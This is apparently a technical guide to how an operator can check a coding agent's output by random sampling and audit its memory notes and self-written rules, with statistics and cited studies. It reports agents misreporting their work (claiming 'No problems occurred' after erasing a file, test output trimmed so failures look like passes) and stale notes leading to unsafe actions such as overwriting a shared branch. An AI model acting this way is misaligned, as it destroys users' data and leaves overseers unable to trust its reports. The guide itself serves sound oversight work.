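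The formula slightly understates the chance when the sample is a sizeable part of the whole. An operator doesn't read the same change twice, so each sound change they set aside makes the remaining ones a little more likely to be faulty. If 10 of the month's 200 changes are faulty and a perfect reader checks 20, the chance that all ten faulty changes are among the 180 unread ones is

180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 = 0.34

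so the reader finds at least one 66% of the time, compared with 64% from the simpler formula. For a 95% chance they need 51 checks instead of 59.

### Common faults and rare ones

Once the body of work is large, the number of checks needed hardly depends on its size. At a given fault rate, a random pick is equally likely to be faulty whether it comes from 2,000 changes or 200,000. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, likewise treats population size as almost irrelevant unless the population is very small. At ten minutes each, 59 checks take about ten hours, and that total barely grows as the agent delivers more work.

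A rule such as "read 2% of the changes" works poorly because its chance of catching a problem depends on how many changes there are. IPPC calculates that when 10% of items are infested, a 2% sample has a 35% chance of finding the infestation in a shipment of 200 and a 99.8% chance in a shipment of 3,000. Checking fewer than 30 items would give a 95% chance in either shipment.

The same share of faulty changes means more faults in a larger body of work. If 5% of 10,000 changes are faulty, that is 500 faulty changes. An operator may care more about the number of faults than the share, in which case the sample has to grow with the work. These figures, also from IPPC, assume a reader who notices every fault in the changes they check and wants a 95% chance of finding at least one.

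| Changes delivered | Checks needed if 5% are faulty | Checks needed if exactly 10 are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 51 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 258 |
| 2,000 | 58 | 517 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 2,588 |

Finding one of ten faulty changes means reading about a quarter of the work, however much there is.

For the same reason, random checks are an impractical way to find rare faults, such as a single change that deletes customers' records. If 0.5% of changes are faulty, the operator needs 598 checks for a 95% chance of finding one, about three times the month's output. At that rate, only one of the month's 200 changes would be faulty, and the operator would have to read 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

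Catching a rare fault requires a check that covers every change, such as a test or an automated scan. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used AI models to scan records of agents at work for signs of flawed tasks, such as tasks where the agent could see the answer. The scanners found several real flaws, including some that a person reading records at random would probably have missed. They also overlooked other flaws, and their accuracy varied a good deal from one set of tasks to another.

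### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the operator reads n changes and finds nothing wrong. To see how many faults could still be there, take the largest p for which a clean sample would turn up at least 5% of the time. With a perfect reader, that is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an operator who finds no faults in 60 checks can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the changes are faulty, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20. The PCAOB likewise accepts 60 items without an error as evidence that the error rate is no more than 5%. Drug-safety specialists apply the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that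 the drug may still cause that side effect.

The exact calculation for the month's 200 changes is slightly more favourable. If 60 checks find no faults, it puts the upper limit at eight faulty changes, or 4%, all among the 140 that nobody has read.

A reader who misses some faults also has to divide by their detection rate, s, which makes the limit 3/(ns). If they recognise half of the faulty changes, 60 clean checks show only that at most about 10% are faulty. Mohl and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated how many records they needed to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more. They assumed that people would recognise 80% of flaws and scanners 50%, which meant about 75 records for people and 120 for scanners.

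The upper limit on the fault rate for one kind of change depends on how many changes of that kind the operator has read. If only 12 of the 60 clean checks covered database changes, as many as 22% of database changes could still be faulty.

Finding one fault in 60 checks raises the upper limit on the fault rate for a large body of work from 5% to nearly 8%. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Congress's audit office, advises that after finding an error the evaluator can extend the review, perhaps to the whole population. That is sensible for serious faults but takes a lot of work for small ones. If every fault found led to a wider review, a sample of 51 would trigger one 45% of the time even in a good month with only two faulty changes out of 200.

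Acceptance sampling avoids this by tolerating a few faults. In GAO's example, evaluators check 180 of 2,500 typed-in questionnaires and accept the batch if no more than six contain errors. The method comes from factories that make similar goods continuously, and its guarantees hold on average over many batches, so GAO warns against relying on it for a single one. An agent's work is rarely that consistent, since the operator may switch to a new model or move the agent from the checkout to the payroll system halfway through the month.

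The operator should settle the rule for choosing results before looking at any of them. IPPC forbids drawing a second sample in the hope of a better result. If the log for a chosen change is missing and the change can't be checked another way, the operator should ordinarily count it as faulty, as PCAOB advises for missing documents, and not replace it with one that is easier to check.

### Why better work is harder to check

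A reader's detection rate falls when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made screeners four times as likely to miss one. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

If this carries over to code, an agent that improves becomes harder to check because its faults are rarer and because the reader, who now almost never sees one, recognises a smaller share of them. Suppose the share of faulty changes falls from 5% to 1%, and the share of faults the reader recognises falls from 80% to 50%. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one fault rises from 74 to 598. If the reader still recognised 80% of faults, it would rise only to 373.

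Planting known faults among the items to be reviewed can help a reviewer find the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays that always contained one and pointed it out afterwards. In a second experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one. Planted crashes would therefore probably do little to help an operator notice a wrong price. The size of the benefit in code review is unknown, because reviewing a change takes many minutes and the students searched each display in seconds.

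Planted faults also let the operator estimate s instead of guessing it. A colleague or a script can mix copies of changes with known faults into the reading list, keeping them well away from the live system. If the operator catches 10 out of 20, the estimate is 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The other remedy is to add a second human reader. In the breast-screening study, planted cases improved detection no more than having two people screen did.

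### Random and targeted samples

The calculations so far assume that every change is equally likely to be selected. The simplest way to ensure this is to number the changes in version control's own list and have a spreadsheet draw the numbers at random. PCAOB also accepts haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system, but IPPC warns that this risks unconscious bias. An operator choosing by eye will probably favour short changes, and drawing random numbers takes only a minute.

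Reading every tenth change works nearly as well as choosing changes at random, unless the work follows a regular pattern. GAO gives the example of a payroll on which every 25th employee is a supervisor, where a sample of every 25th name might contain only supervisors. Similarly, if each of the agent's plans covers ten changes and always ends with a tidy-up, an operator who reads every tenth change could see only tidy-ups.

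Targeted selection finds more faults than random selection when the operator has a good idea of where the faults are. Likely candidates include changes on which two reviewing agents disagreed, changes that edit existing tests, and changes whose work reports contain claims the log doesn't support. Suppose 50 changes look suspicious and contain eight of the month's ten faulty ones. Twenty random picks from those 50 have a 99% chance of including a faulty change, compared with 66% for 20 picks from the whole month. If the 50 contain only one faulty change, the chance drops to 40%.

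An operator who finds no faults in a targeted sample also learns little about the rest of the work. IPPC accepts targeted samples for finding pests but not for estimating how common they are. An operator who wants to find faults and estimate how common they are can review some changes that look suspicious and others picked at random, using only the random ones for the estimate.

### Full review for what can't be undone

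Some changes are too risky to check only by sampling. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which the risk of sampling isn't justified, and to leave those items out of the sample. For an operator, these are mainly irreversible changes, such as a script that deletes old customer accounts.

As a rough guide, a review saves time on average when psL is greater than c, where p is the chance that the result contains a fault, s is the chance that the review catches it, L is the hours lost if the fault gets through, and c is the hours the review takes. If a 45-minute review catches 80% of faults and a missed fault would waste 100 hours, the review saves time when the chance of a fault is above about 0.9%. If a missed fault would take one hour to repair, the chance would have to be above about 94%.

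The operator has to review an irreversible change before it runs, and might not hear about the damage afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

The operator can then group the remaining changes by how much harm a fault would do and draw a separate random sample from each group. Suppose 10 of the month's changes are irreversible, 40 involve payments or personal data, and 150 are ordinary. The operator has time for 50 reviews and uses 10 on the irreversible changes. The table shows two ways to use the other 40, assuming that two of the payment and data changes and eight of the ordinary ones are faulty, and that the reviewer notices every fault in the changes they read.

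| Group | Sample in proportion to size | Chance of finding a fault | Equal samples | Chance of finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 payment and data changes | 8 | 36% | 20 | 76% |
| 150 ordinary changes | 32 | 86% | 20 | 69% |

Most operators should use equal samples, because these more than double the chance of finding a fault where it would do the most harm and reduce the chance in the ordinary group by much less.

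If the groups are sampled at different rates, the operator has to estimate the number of faults in each group separately and then add the estimates. If 2 of the 20 sampled payment and data changes are faulty, the estimate for that group is 4 out of 40. If 1 of the 20 sampled ordinary changes is faulty, the estimate is 7.5 out of 150. The total is 11.5 out of 190, or about 6%. Dividing the three faults by the 40 sampled changes gives 7.5%, which is too high because the riskier group is overrepresented in the sample.

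### Faults that come in clusters

An agent that misreads the discount rule may repeat the mistake in every change it makes that day. Reading six changes from the same session then shows the operator little more than reading one. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* deals with the same problem in herds, where animals that live together tend to have the same diseases. The remedy is to increase the sample size by the design effect,

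D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of items the operator checks in each cluster and ρ measures how alike the items in a cluster are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. If an operator reads six changes from each of ten sessions and ρ is 0.2, D is 2. The 60 checks are then worth only 30, and a clean result limits the share of faulty changes to 10% instead of 5%. If ρ is 1, they are worth ten, and as many as a quarter of the changes could be faulty.

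In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested AI code reviewers on eight cases. One arrangement made 178 claims without an error. If the claims were independent, this would put the error rate below about 2.1%, but they weren't, so Kwon declined to use that figure. In the same study, a two-pass review found 22 of 24 planted defects and a one-pass review found 14. The probability of a gap that large by chance was 1.7% before Kwon corrected for clustering and 6.25% afterwards, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

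Picking single changes at random from the whole month avoids the loss from clustering, though the operator then has to understand more separate pieces of work. Clustering does help when a random pick turns out to be faulty, because the other changes from the same session are the best place to look next.

### When the agent picks the sample

If the agent chooses which 20 changes the operator reads, the check depends on trusting the agent. Even an agent that isn't hiding anything may well respond to a request for good examples of the month's work by offering the changes it tested most thoroughly, which are the least likely to be faulty. The share of faulty changes in that selection could be close to zero when the share in the whole month is 5%, so the formula would not apply to the month's work.

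After the agent has finished, the operator should draw a random sample from the list of changes in version control and read the code itself, because the agent's summaries repeat whatever it wrongly believes about its code. GAO recommends that those under review not know which items the evaluators will select. Similarly, an agent that can't know which changes its operator will read can't take more care over those than over the rest.

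An AI reviewer left to decide how much to check may check everything or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts after being told how often they contained errors. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, and nine lookups covered a whole draft. Checking everything was therefore worthwhile if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. In almost all of the 540 reviews, Claude checked either everything or nothing, switching near that rate. This lost little time in the experiment, but a reviewer that checks nothing when it expects few errors won't find out if that expectation is wrong. An operator who wants 20 changes reviewed should specify which ones.

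### The 474 deleted files

A large, random, carefully read sample can still have no chance of finding a fault if the operator draws it from the wrong list. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files*, a first-person account, gives a clear example. The operator had asked an agent to clean up a folder of personal notes. The agent copied the bookmarks into a table and deleted 474 files. It reported what the files had contained and which few it had kept.

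The owner counted the deletions in version control, and the count matched the report. They also opened four of the files the agent had kept and compared about eight of the table's 723 rows with the original notes. Everything they checked was correct.

Later that night, a separately written program found 196 web addresses missing from the table. The agent's conversion had taken only the first address from each note, and 90 notes contained more than one. The owner recovered the missing addresses from the deleted files, which were still in version control, and the table grew to 919 rows.

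The eight rows had come from notes with a single link, which the conversion handled correctly. But checking more rows wouldn't have helped much, because a missing address has no row to check. The owner could have compared all 723 addresses with the notes, found every one accurate, and still overlooked the missing ones. The PCAOB likewise warns auditors that they can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for sales that a company failed to record, an auditor starts from the shipping documents and checks that each shipment appears in the accounts.

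Here, that meant starting from the notes. With one row per note, there were presumably about 723 notes with links, so roughly one in eight had lost something. Checking that every address in eight random notes had reached the table would have exposed the fault about two times in three, and checking 23 notes would have exposed it 95% of the time. A full comparison would have found all 196. A short program can do this by listing every address in the original notes with its source note and reporting each one that has no matching row. This takes hardly any of the operator's time and doesn't require trusting the agent, as long as the program doesn't reuse the agent's conversion code.

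The comparison has to match individual items, since totals can agree by accident. The account includes an exercise with five made-up notes, in which one faulty conversion replaces an address with a wrong one. The numbers of rows, different addresses and notes kept all stay the same, so only matching each address to its note reveals the error. In another version, the addresses are all correct, but the conversion has dropped a sentence telling visitors which entrance to use when it rains. Software can confirm that such a sentence survived, but only after a person has decided it should be kept. Reading a random sample of the original notes is a reasonable way to estimate how many contain something worth keeping.

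## Checking the facts in the agent's memory

An agent's memory, like the table of bookmarks, is a condensed copy of information from somewhere else, so the operator can check it against the original. In the example month, 110 of the 150 memory records store facts, such as which file contains the discount code or which database version the shop runs.

### Where the notes are and when the agent reads them

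Coding agents usually keep their own notes separate from notes people write. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes both kinds for Claude Code. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold build commands, conventions and other project information. Claude writes "auto memory", which is on by default. Each note in it has its own file and one line in an index, MEMORY.md.

| File | Usual writer | When Claude receives it |
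|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | People | In full at the start of every session |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | People | When Claude reads files in that subfolder |
| MEMORY.md | Claude | The first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first, at the start of every session |
| Individual note files | Claude | When Claude chooses to open them |

The top of the index loads at the start of every session, so an error there affects every session, while an error in an individual note does no harm until Claude opens the file. A correct entry on line 250 of the index may not help, because that line doesn't load at the start. Operators can run `/context` to see which files have loaded and `/memory` to read and edit them.

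Other coding agents handle memory similarly. In Codex, notes written by the agent are off by default, and OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams to keep required guidance in AGENTS.md, the equivalent of CLAUDE.md, or in other project documents. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, the editor loads the first 200 lines of a user's personal notes in every session and keeps project notes separately.

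Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, stores each fact about a project with a citation to the code that supports it. Before using the fact, it checks the citation against the current code. It also deletes any fact that goes unused for 28 days. Of these designs, Copilot's is the easiest to review, because a reviewer can compare every fact about the project with the code it cites.

### Why a wrong note costs more than a wrong report

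A false note in the agent's memory can do more lasting harm than a false sentence in a work report, because it can make the agent repeat the same mistake in later sessions.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, measured the effect of three outdated lines from real open-source projects. In 732 runs, two models fixed planted bugs with each line left outdated, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that had since moved, and agents used the old path in 78 of the 80 runs with that outdated line. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two additional tool calls in each of its runs with the outdated line, about a third more work than with the corrected one.

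Agents wasted only two steps, but they wasted them again in each new run because none of them repaired the file. They still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the maintainer would have seen nothing wrong. More seriously, the agents often shortened the test output in a way that made the failed command look successful. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests.

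An outdated line causes extra effort only when the work leads the agent to it. The researchers detected no extra effort with either of the other two lines. With one of them, the agents never used the old path because their tasks didn't require it.

Agents may follow a wrong note even when they can see it is wrong. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

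Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that text on a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training would give an outdated line in the file priority over the current code.

Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it, and to report every inconsistency. Those reports also give the operator a list of notes to check. But in this experiment the documentation was always the outdated source. If the shop's documentation correctly lists the discount as starting at €100 and the code wrongly excludes orders of exactly €100, the same sentence could lead the agent to preserve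 the fault. Limiting the instruction to style and structure is safer.

An agent can also cite a wrong note as evidence. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied a chat assistant that remembers conversations and images. The researchers traced 394 wrong answers and found that 62% went wrong while the assistant was writing, updating or retrieving its notes, before it began to answer. When they planted errors in the notes, some survived to the end and the assistant quoted them in support of its answers. An operator who asks a coding agent how it knows something may likewise get the faulty note as proof.

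### Whether the evidence supported the note

The operator needs to know whether the evidence supported a fact when the agent recorded it, whether the fact is still true, and what the agent has built on it since. The answers can differ. For example, a note that the database runs version 14 may have been right in March but wrong since an upgrade in May. Correcting the note in June doesn't fix the conclusions the agent drew from it after the upgrade.

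*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examines whether the evidence supports a note when it is written. Its audit method, DerivAudit, compares each note with the passages its writer cited, then with a wider selection from the earlier conversation. Liu and Zhao applied it to 400 notes that models wrote from two collections of long chats.

Going by the published percentages, the cited passages alone did not support 187 of the 400 notes. The wider history contained the missing evidence for 112 of these, about 60%. A reviewer who opens only the cited passage would therefore reject many sound notes. After the wider search, 17% of all notes in one collection and 21% in the other remained unsupported, though some of those may have support that the search missed.

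A note can be unsupported even if everything it mentions is true. Liu and Zhao give the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". A conversation may establish that the user moved and had a new job, without anyone giving the job as the reason. One of the real notes described a woman as already building a sports academy with her friends' support, when she only hoped to found one and had a supportive circle of friends.

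Coding agents can easily make the same kind of mistake about causes. For example, an agent might update the shop's payment library on Tuesday, see the checkout tests fail on Wednesday, and record "The checkout tests fail because of the new payment library".

| Part of the note | Evidence in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updated the library | The installation command and its output | Supported |
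| The checkout tests failed afterwards | Wednesday's test run | Supported |
| The update caused the failure | No run with the old library and everything else unchanged | Unsupported |

The agent's note might blame a new library for a failure that was really caused by an expired password for the test server. Until someone corrects the note, later sessions may avoid the library or waste time replacing it.

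Liu and Zhao also tested whether models could keep unsupported notes out of memory. They gave three openly available models the wider history and had them check both the facts and the connections between them. The models accepted 91% to 97% of the supported notes, but also 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones. When the models had the wider history but didn't check the connections separately, two of the three accepted more unsupported notes than they had with the citations alone.

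Models seem to accept false notes partly because the details are plausible. In a controlled test, one model accepted between 65% and 88% of false combinations, depending on the checking method, when the history contained the true facts behind them, but at most 10% when irrelevant text replaced those facts. Asking for more detailed checks can make a model reject sound notes. When another model had to confirm four additional true details, its acceptance of sound notes fell from 93% to 3%.

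The results come from chat histories, not coding sessions, and stronger models might do better. Models also produced most of the reference labels, though these labels matched a human review of a sample 96% of the time. The results are still a good reason not to treat a second model's approval as proof of a claim about causes. The operator can instead have the agent run the checkout tests with the old library and see whether they pass.

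When an agent rewrites its notes, they can also end up saying things their original source doesn't support. Liu and Zhao had notes merged and rewritten repeatedly, and measured the share that had changed the time of an event. By the fourth round, that share had risen from 8% to 70% for one model and from 7% to 91% for another. Other conditions varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. Claude Code prompts Claude to merge and shorten entries when the index gets too long, so it is worth comparing old notes with their original source as well as with the previous version.

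### Whether the fact is still true

A stored fact becomes stale when what it describes changes and nobody updates the note. This seems to be common in files that people maintain. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by Treude and Baltes that found outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 projects. Even busy, well-run projects have the problem: according to Xu and Wu, an instruction file for Codex itself included, for 24 days, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

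Code based on an outdated fact in the agent's memory may look reasonable. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which a specification for a combat system still listed old data fields after the code had moved to a new system. An agent connected its damage calculations to the old fields, and only testing revealed the error.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage one wrong record can do. The researchers gave an agent 150 coding tasks in which a particular record mattered, and changed or deleted only that record.

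| State of the record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong at first, with StateWise checking and repairing it | 93.3% | 0% |

In one example, an outdated record indicated that a shared branch was unprotected, so the agent tried to overwrite the branch's history. With the record corrected, the agent opened a pull request instead.

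Deleting the wrong record prevented most of the unsafe actions but left the agent without information it needed. Mehtiyev and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Sonnet needed as many tool calls when it had no test command as when it had the outdated one. Operators should therefore replace a wrong fact with the right one whenever they can find it.

StateWise checks the agent's memory just before the agent takes an action that would change something. It removes or alters one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, the agent was relying on that record, so StateWise checks whether the record is still valid. It uses read-only commands for facts that a machine can observe and asks the developer about their intentions. It then saves any correction, has the agent plan again, and checks the new action before allowing it. These extra checks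 may be why the agent did better with StateWise than with a record that was correct from the start.

Simpler measures helped much less. Asking for approval before each action prevented unsafe actions, but only 36% of the outcomes were correct, since refusing an action doesn't supply the missing fact. When the researchers told the agent to look up current information itself, it did so in 105 of 150 tasks, and 42% of the outcomes were correct.

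Saving the correction also helps with later tasks. In sequences of four tasks that began with a wrong record, agents with StateWise completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, while agents that kept the wrong record completed 1%.

The researchers built these tasks around a record that could decide the outcome, so one wrong fact among 110 wouldn't normally halve an agent's success rate. They also simulated the developer's answers, which were presumably more reliable than a busy person's. In a separate check of 100 real coding sessions, they found 40 possible cases where an agent relied on outdated information and a failure, a correction from the user or an unsafe change followed. Because a model identified these cases, they suggest that the problem occurs in practice but don't establish how often.

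Copilot's citation check is a simpler defence against stale facts. GitHub (2026) planted false facts in projects, with citations to irrelevant or missing code, and reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the records. That is encouraging, but GitHub was testing its own product, and a citation to missing code is easy to catch. An agent could more easily miss a small change in meaning when the cited code is still in place.

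### What the agent has built on the fact

After correcting a fact, the operator still has to deal with the conclusions the agent drew from it. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, simulated a supply-chain assistant that received 24 facts in each of 50 episodes. Six of the facts were wrong at first, and the assistant had already drawn and stored conclusions by the time the corrections arrived. Later answers were right 90.7% of the time when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory, and 99.6% of the time when the researchers removed it.

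Most conclusions that depended on a corrected fact didn't need repair. For one model, there were 2,630 pairs of a corrected fact and a conclusion that depended on it, and only 682 of the conclusions (26%) were wrong. For example, an agent might store "The full test run needs Redis" because both the cart tests and the login tests need it. If the cart tests stop using Redis, the conclusion is still true because the login tests need it. But if the agent had stored "Only the cart and login tests need Redis", the same change would make that conclusion wrong.

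So a system can record fewer links between notes. It needs to keep a set of facts that would establish the conclusion even if all the others changed. Chae and colleagues call this set a certificate. In the Redis example, the fact about the login tests is a certificate by itself, so nobody has to recheck the conclusion as long as that fact remains true.

The researchers asked a model to name the notes that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the model's links reached about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but these included 95% to 100% of the wrong ones. The same number of random links reached about two thirds of the wrong ones. Depending on how the system chose the links, it could rework 44% to 57% fewer conclusions than by following every dependency, with almost no loss of accuracy.

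The saving nearly disappears when each step depends entirely on the one before. If the agent got a server address from its note about the payment provider, and a network setting from that address, a new provider probably changes all three. On public test questions of this kind, correcting a fact changed between 94% and 100% of the conclusions that depended on it. Recording the links can also take more work than it saves. In the simulated episodes, one model used about 100,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per episode to record them, which saved fewer than 3,000 tokens of repair work.

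With 110 facts, the operator can use a simpler method, in which each derived note should name the notes it came from. After correcting a fact, the operator can then search for everything that depends on it and recheck it all. They should also review code the agent wrote while the wrong fact was in memory, because correcting the note won't change the code. Claude opens individual notes with its ordinary file tools, so the session log should help show which sessions used the note.

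### Reviewing 110 facts in two hours

A reviewable record contains the fact, its source, the date someone last checked it, and any other notes it depends on. The source might be a log entry, a passage in a document, or the name of the person who made a decision. It shouldn't be the agent's own work report, which would only show that the agent has made the claim before.

Claude Code dates many of its notes by their latest edit. If Claude shortened a note yesterday, the note has yesterday's date even if nobody has checked the fact since spring. The operator therefore needs a separate date for the last check.

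Before starting, the operator should look for facts worded as rules. Xu and Wu point out that "Use print() for progress messages" sounds like a command but may only describe how the code looked when someone wrote the line. If so, the operator can check it against the code. "Run the tests before you commit" is a real rule, so it doesn't belong in this review.

Suppose a script can test 70 of the 110 facts, mostly file locations, software versions and settings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends having software recalculate counts, confirm paths, and run documented commands in a clean environment. In the shop, the tests might look like this:

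| Stored fact | What the script does |
|---|---|
| The discount code is in checkout/discount.py | Confirms that the file exists and contains the discount function |
| The live server runs Python 3.12 | Reads the version from the server |
| Customer sessions expire after 30 minutes | Reads the current setting |
| A particular command runs the checkout tests | Runs the command in a clean copy and confirms that at least one test ran |

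The script has to check more than whether the file exists or the command finishes. The discount function may have moved while the old file remained, and agents in Mehtiyev and colleagues' study saw test commands appear to succeed without running anything. To find the outdated lines for that study, the researchers used a script to compare every path in the instruction files with the project's current files and history. Two coding agents then reviewed each path that had once existed but no longer did, because an instruction file may mention an old location without recommending it.

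A person has to check the other 40 facts against their sources, which takes about three minutes each, or two hours in all. For example, to check "The refund test fails because the payment provider's test server rounds to whole euros", the operator needs to find the experiment that established the cause, and then find out whether the provider has changed its server since. If a fact is about someone's intentions, such as a plan to drop the provider in June, the operator has to ask that person.

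The operator marks each fact as true, wrong or unresolved. They correct the wrong ones, update the source and date, and recheck whatever depends on them. StateWise has a sensible approach to unresolved facts, in which the agent shouldn't take an action that depends on one until someone has settled it. The operator can label the note as unconfirmed and put a permission prompt on any risky action that relies on it.

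At the earlier estimate of five minutes per record, the 110 facts would have taken more than nine hours. The saving may be smaller with Claude Code's auto memory, because Claude skips facts it can work out from the code, including file paths, so a person will need to check a larger share of the facts it keeps. If a person had to check all 110 facts at three minutes each, the review would take five and a half hours.

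Even three minutes is realistic only if the record names its source. If the operator has to spend 15 minutes searching for the evidence behind each fact, checking all 40 takes ten hours. Some searches will fail because the old session log is gone.

Recording sources and dates also saves the operator from rechecking every fact each month. A script can list the facts whose sources have changed since the last check, and the operator reviews only those and the new ones. *Codified Context* describes a similar script that runs at the start of a session and warns when code has changed without an update to the matching notes. If 8 of the 40 facts have changed sources and the agent has added 12 new ones, the operator has 20 facts to review, which takes an hour. Without sources and dates, the operator would have to review all 52, and the number would keep growing.

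This check scales if the agent needs fewer new facts per change as it gets to know the project. That seems likely, because hundreds of changes can involve the same database and the same few settings. But someone has to check the original source of any fact that a script can't test, or the result will depend on trusting the agent.

### What a list of true facts can leave out

Even if all 110 facts are true, the most important one can be missing. Suppose the shop's test server shares a database with the live shop, and the agent never recorded this. Checking the recorded facts would not reveal the omission. To find omissions, the operator has to start from the work. They can list the corrections they gave the agent during the month and the failures in the logs, then look for a note that covers each one.

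True facts can also be badly chosen. Thirty accurate entries about folders that the agent could list in a second may push a warning about the shared database past line 200 of the index. Claude Code's /doctor command checks CLAUDE.md files and suggests removing information Claude can get from the code. Copilot limits the clutter by deleting facts that go unused for 28 days, but that is too short for something the shop needs only when it prepares its quarterly tax return.

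A true note can mislead by what it leaves out. For example, the note "The discount tests pass for orders of €50 and €150" is accurate, and a script would confirm it every month. But an agent that reads it may conclude that the discount works and never try an order of exactly €100. The operator has to look at the work the agent does with a true note to find out whether the note helps.

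## Judging the rules and lessons the agent writes for itself

The other 40 memory records in the example month are stored rules. Suppose one of them is "Skip the slow tests for small changes". The operator can't look up whether this rule is right, because it involves a tradeoff between the time the tests take and the faults they catch, and it generalizes from past changes to all future ones. But the rule rests on facts that the operator can look up, so a review can start by separating out those facts.

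### Taking one rule apart

Suppose the slow tests take 25 minutes and run orders through the shop from basket to payment. The agent wrote its rule after 60 small changes in which these tests caught nothing the fast tests had missed.

| Part of the rule | Kind | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The slow tests take 25 minutes | Fact | A script, from the log |
| They caught nothing extra in the last 60 small changes | Fact | A script, from the log, once someone has defined "small" |
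| They will rarely catch anything in later small changes | Inference | Someone who knows the code, with the help of more test runs |
| The time saved is worth the faults that get through | Value judgement | The operator, or whoever bears the loss |

The inference is weaker than it looks, because by the rule of three, 60 clean results still allow for a fault in up to 5% of small changes. That limit holds only if later changes resemble the earlier ones. If most of the 60 corrected wording on the help pages, they are little evidence that an edit to the discount code is safe, since one missing character there can cause the €100 fault.

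More testing can't settle the value judgement. If a missed fault takes ten hours to find and repair, then at a 5% fault rate, skipping the tests saves 25 minutes of computer time per change but adds, on average, 30 minutes of work for someone. At a 1% fault rate, it adds six minutes. Whether skipping them is worthwhile depends on how urgently the shop needs its changes and how much it minds annoying customers. A second model can recount the test runs and point out the weak inference, but its estimate of how much risk the shop will accept would be a guess.

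Breaking the rule into its parts may also suggest a better one. The agent could hand over small changes after the fast tests and run the slow tests overnight. This would save nearly as much waiting, and the operator would still learn about faults that might go unnoticed under the original rule, which skips the slow tests.

### How a deleted rule can come back

Suppose the agent follows its rule for 40 changes before the operator deletes the rule. The logs now contain 40 small changes that passed the fast tests and drew no complaints. If the agent searches those logs for lessons in a later session, it could easily conclude that the fast tests are enough.

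In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) use the term "error reproduction" for cases where a faulty rule shapes the agent's work and the agent then infers the same fault again from the record of that work. Deleting the rule leaves that record in place, along with any other rules the agent has already inferred from it.

To look for error reproduction in practice, the researchers traced which stored rules the agent had retrieved when it produced each record, and which new rules it drew from those records. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records produced with a flagged rule, in one case by 55 percentage points. Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but so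 could difficult tasks, if the agent retrieved both the old and the new rules more often for those tasks. How often faulty rules return is still unknown.

The same paper compares four kinds of memory. Three openly available models practised household chores in a text-based world, online shopping and school science experiments for ten rounds. After each round, the researchers tested them on tasks they had not practised. The fourth kind of memory, Anti-Persistence, keeps only the records of past tasks. It can use records of similar tasks to write guidance for the current one, and it discards that guidance afterwards.

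| What the agent keeps | Average success over nine settings | Llama 4 Scout on chores | Gemma 4 on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of past tasks | 53.5% | 41.6% | 51.7% |
| Rules inferred from them | 49.0% | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| Both | 49.3% | 33.3% | 56.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 54.7% | 54.1% |

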